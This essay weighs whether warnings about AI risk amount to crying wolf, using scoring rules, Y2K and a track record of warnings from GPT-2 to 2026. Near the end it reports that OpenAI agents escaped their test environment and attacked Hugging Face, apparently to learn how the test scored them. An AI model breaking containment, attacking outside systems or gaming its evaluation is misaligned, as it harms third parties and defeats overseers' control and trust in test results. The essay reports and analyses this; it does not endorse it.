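Some defenders of people who warn about AI argue that a good lookout should raise many false alarms. If losing a flock to a wolf is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, preventing the loss is worth up to 99 false alarms. The boy who cried wolf was lying, but people now make the same accusation against anyone who worried openly about something that turned out well. These defenders think it is a mistake to reply that nobody serious ever warned about an earlier AI model. They say people who reply this way accept that a single false alarm is shameful, which encourages others to save their one warning for a danger that nobody can deny.

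*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes a boy who twice warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. No wolf appears, so the villagers decide he is an alarmist, ignore his third warning and get eaten. The two false alarms were weak evidence against him, favouring a probability of 0.5% over 5% by only 1.1 to 1. One reader objected that it matters what the boy means. If he means that a wolf might come on any evening, the villagers misunderstand him when they run out at once. But if he raises a full alarm whenever he thinks there is a 5% chance that a wolf is already there, they may reasonably treat him like an oversensitive car alarm.

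One objection to tolerating false alarms is that an alarmist can escape all blame by saying, whatever happens, that she only called the disaster possible. Those who defend frequent warnings admit this difficulty. They propose to keep detailed records of what a person or movement has predicted and score the predictions numerically, instead of denouncing every warning that comes to nothing.

*Scoring rules* do this. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 10% scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the disaster comes. If the true probability is p and she states s, her average score is

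*p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)*

She can't change the last term, so she does best by making s equal to p. A rule with this property is *proper*: neither exaggerating nor playing down a danger improves the expected score. An alarmist who says 60% when the true probability is 1% adds about 0.35 to her average score, while one who says 10% adds only 0.008.

The *logarithmic score* more heavily penalizes people who dismiss a danger that turns out to be real. The penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If no disaster comes, the penalty is 0.105 for a forecast of 10% and 0.010 for a forecast of 1%. If one does come, the penalties are 2.3 and 4.6, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. After 32 warnings without a disaster, the total penalties of the 10% and 1% forecasters differ by about 3.05, the natural logarithm of 21, so the track-record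 calculation is equivalent to comparing their logarithmic scores.

A fair comparison requires everyone, including the critics, to answer the same questions. A person who answers only easy questions, or who puts 1% on everything in a quiet period, can get an excellent score without any skill. Anyone who refuses to give a probability and a date should get no credit if the disaster comes. A scoring rule measures only the quality of the probabilities. If a warner's score is good and her audience still finds her warnings too frequent, they disagree with her about the costs of false alarms and missed disasters.

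Several people have begun to keep such records for AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares numerical forecasts with results. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. *Situational Awareness A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The grades are one person's judgement, so the grader asked others to check them.

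Some people who warned about AI do well by this standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 report on how AI might escape human control, published his predictions for 2026 in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls them "frighteningly accurate". Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, writes that he dismissed worries about AI in 2015 and now has much more trust in the people who held them. He says they were right about how important AI would become, but that they disagreed among themselves about its dangers. People also remember the forecasters who were right and forget many who were wrong, so one successful forecaster is weaker evidence than a full survey.

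### When the warning prevents the disaster

Even a perfect scoring rule gives misleading results if the warnings change the outcome. Suppose a warner gives 100 warnings, each with a true 10% chance of disaster if nobody acts. People act on 80 of them, and acting prevents nine disasters in ten. We would then expect 2 disasters among the 20 ignored warnings and 0.8 among the other 80, for a total of 2.8. Her 10% forecasts were calibrated, but they look about 3.6 times too high. Her record would look even worse if people trusted her more and acted on more of her warnings.

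The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers feared failures in banks, hospitals and power grids. They worked on repairs for over a decade, mostly before the public noticed, and governments spent billions. A United Nations centre tracked each country's progress, and Russia and the United States cooperated so that a date error in a missile-warning system would not start a nuclear war. On 1 January 2000 little went wrong, and many people concluded that the alarm had been false.

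The repairs are a good reason to reject that conclusion, but they don't prove that every part of the alarm was justified. Some countries that spent much less, including Italy, also had few serious failures. The danger may have been smaller than the experts thought, or those countries may have benefited from repaired software bought from abroad, and the small number of failures at New Year is consistent with both explanations.

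Better evidence comes from cases where nobody acted. Engineers could set a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and see whether an unrepaired program failed. An AI company could keep a copy of a faulty model in a secure environment and study what it does. Whoever gives the warning can also state two probabilities in advance, one for the disaster if people act and one if they don't. If the company then repairs the model, a year without disaster tests only the first probability. Without separate evidence about the second, an alarmist could excuse every false alarm by claiming to have prevented the disaster.

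### Warnings about AI from 2019 to 2026

The first famous case concerned misuse short of catastrophe. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement does not contain the often-repeated phrase "too dangerous to release".

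OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The staged release can't have prevented much misuse, because alternatives to GPT-2 had probably become available by then, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* observes. If similar models were already circulating without the feared harm, the warning looks like a false alarm for those nine months. OpenAI's broader claim that such technology was making fake content cheaper to produce has held up much better.

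Two public appeals followed in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and wanted developers to show their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) published a one-sentence statement in which leading scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

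Companies went on to train more powerful systems than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed. Critics count this against the signatories, but a request for a pause is a judgement that the risk is too high to accept, which can be right even if the probability of catastrophe is only a few percent. Neither appeal predicted a catastrophe by a given date, so neither can be scored as a false alarm or a hit.

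Both sides issued warnings in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned of "severe risks" from the next generation of AI if companies developed it without enough care. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* described "a chance" of increasingly dangerous systems in the next few years, which is consistent with any outcome.

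Anthropic (2024) thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It also expected AI to gain powerful abilities in hacking and biology that people could misuse, potentially in as little as one to three years. Three years ends in August 2027, which is a reasonable date for checking the claim. The warning about hacking already looks like a hit. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by its account had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system. The warning about biology is still unresolved.

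On the opposing side, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that the bill would stifle innovation and harm California's economy. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the bill partly because rules for only the most expensive models could falsely reassure the public. Because he vetoed it, nobody can find out whether the bill would have done the damage its opponents feared, so their warning can't be shown to be a false alarm. Similarly, the engineers who repaired old software can't prove that they averted a disaster.

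The calls to slow down in 2026 had more evidence behind them. That summer, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test scored them. Axios reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved controlling and monitoring AI well enough to responsibly continue at full speed "for much longer". His colleague Dean Ball called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

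The break-in counts as a hit for the narrow claim that companies cannot reliably contain their own agents. The 2023 pause letter had already stated that not even the creators of AI systems could reliably control them. The break-in does not count as a hit for warnings of catastrophe, because people stopped the agents and the damage was limited. It is better treated as a precursor, and its value as evidence depends on how likely such an escape is to become a disaster.

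| Warning | Probability | Date | Verdict by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 will help people deceive and abuse others (2019) | None | None | False alarm for the first nine months, and not about catastrophe |
| Systems beyond GPT-4 pose profound risks (March 2023) | None | None | Undecided |
| AI poses a risk of extinction (May 2023) | None | None | Undecided |
| The next generation of AI poses severe risks (August 2024) | None | None | Undecided |
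| AI will gain abilities in hacking and biology that people could misuse (August 2024) | None | Possibly within 1–3 years | Hit for hacking, undecided for biology |
| SB 1047 will harm California's economy (2024) | None | None | Untestable after the veto |
| Companies cannot safely keep up full speed for much longer (Pachocki, September 2026) | None | None | Undecided |
| AI will kill all humans (Hubinger, September 2026) | Over 10% | Within ten years | Undecided until 2036 |

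Only Hubinger's warning has both a probability and a date. If humanity survives to 2036, that will favor a critic's estimate of 1% over his 10% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). Most of the other warnings concern the same underlying danger, so counting them as separate failures would count one open question several times.

### Whether people have warned about AI too often

Critics have a stronger case than the table suggests. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem, because companies keep releasing systems that do not end the world. One defender of the advocates looked for a specific, dated prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since failed, and found none. But this informal search relied on a social media post that fewer than 10,000 people saw, many of whom probably agreed with its author.

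The search did find proposals that now look far too strict. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society recommended tough controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations. These included a commitment by developers to stop developing or withdraw any model they couldn't prove trustworthy. At least one model above that limit was already freely available, and it caused no catastrophe. Whoever proposes a rule must think the danger probable enough to justify the rule's cost, even though the proposal is not itself a prediction. If advocates keep proposing limits that turn out to be needlessly low, critics may fairly ask whether those advocates have overestimated the danger or underestimated the cost.

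The same defender suggested that it will be fair to say the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years of early 2025. This commitment is commendable, but the absence of such AI by then would be weaker evidence than that verdict implies. If one forecaster had given it a 50% chance of appearing by the deadline and a critic had given it 5%, its absence would favor the critic's forecast by a ratio of only 1.9 (95% to 50%).

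Companies attract more suspicion, since they may profit from describing their products as dangerous. Some researchers dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt, and many people remembered it in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* points out that Anthropic had said almost the same about its earlier model Opus 4.6, citing "over 500" security flaws instead of "thousands". Mythos scored 83.1% on one standard test of hacking ability and Opus 4.6 66.6%, which Newport treats as a difference of degree. Security experts quoted in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* took the model's abilities seriously, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims. According to *The Drill*, Reuters later judged that the early alarm was overstated.

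Newport's comparison is about finding flaws, but the bigger change was in exploiting them. The Decoder reports that in a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Those figures come from Anthropic, but people outside the company had noticed a change too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had been laughably bad until "the world switched" about a month earlier. The programmer Simon Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create excitement, but that the caution was probably justified this time.

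It is harder to tell whether Mythos would have caused serious harm, because Anthropic gave it to organizations that could repair the flaws before attackers found them. If few attacks follow, the alarm may have been exaggerated or the repairs may have worked. As with GPT-2, once a rival releases a model of similar ability without the same restrictions, outsiders can see what people do with it. The harm they see would be smaller than it would have been in April, though, because Anthropic's partners have already repaired some systems. Anthropic could make the comparison fairer by publishing, before such a release, how many serious attacks it expects in the year after it and how sure it is.
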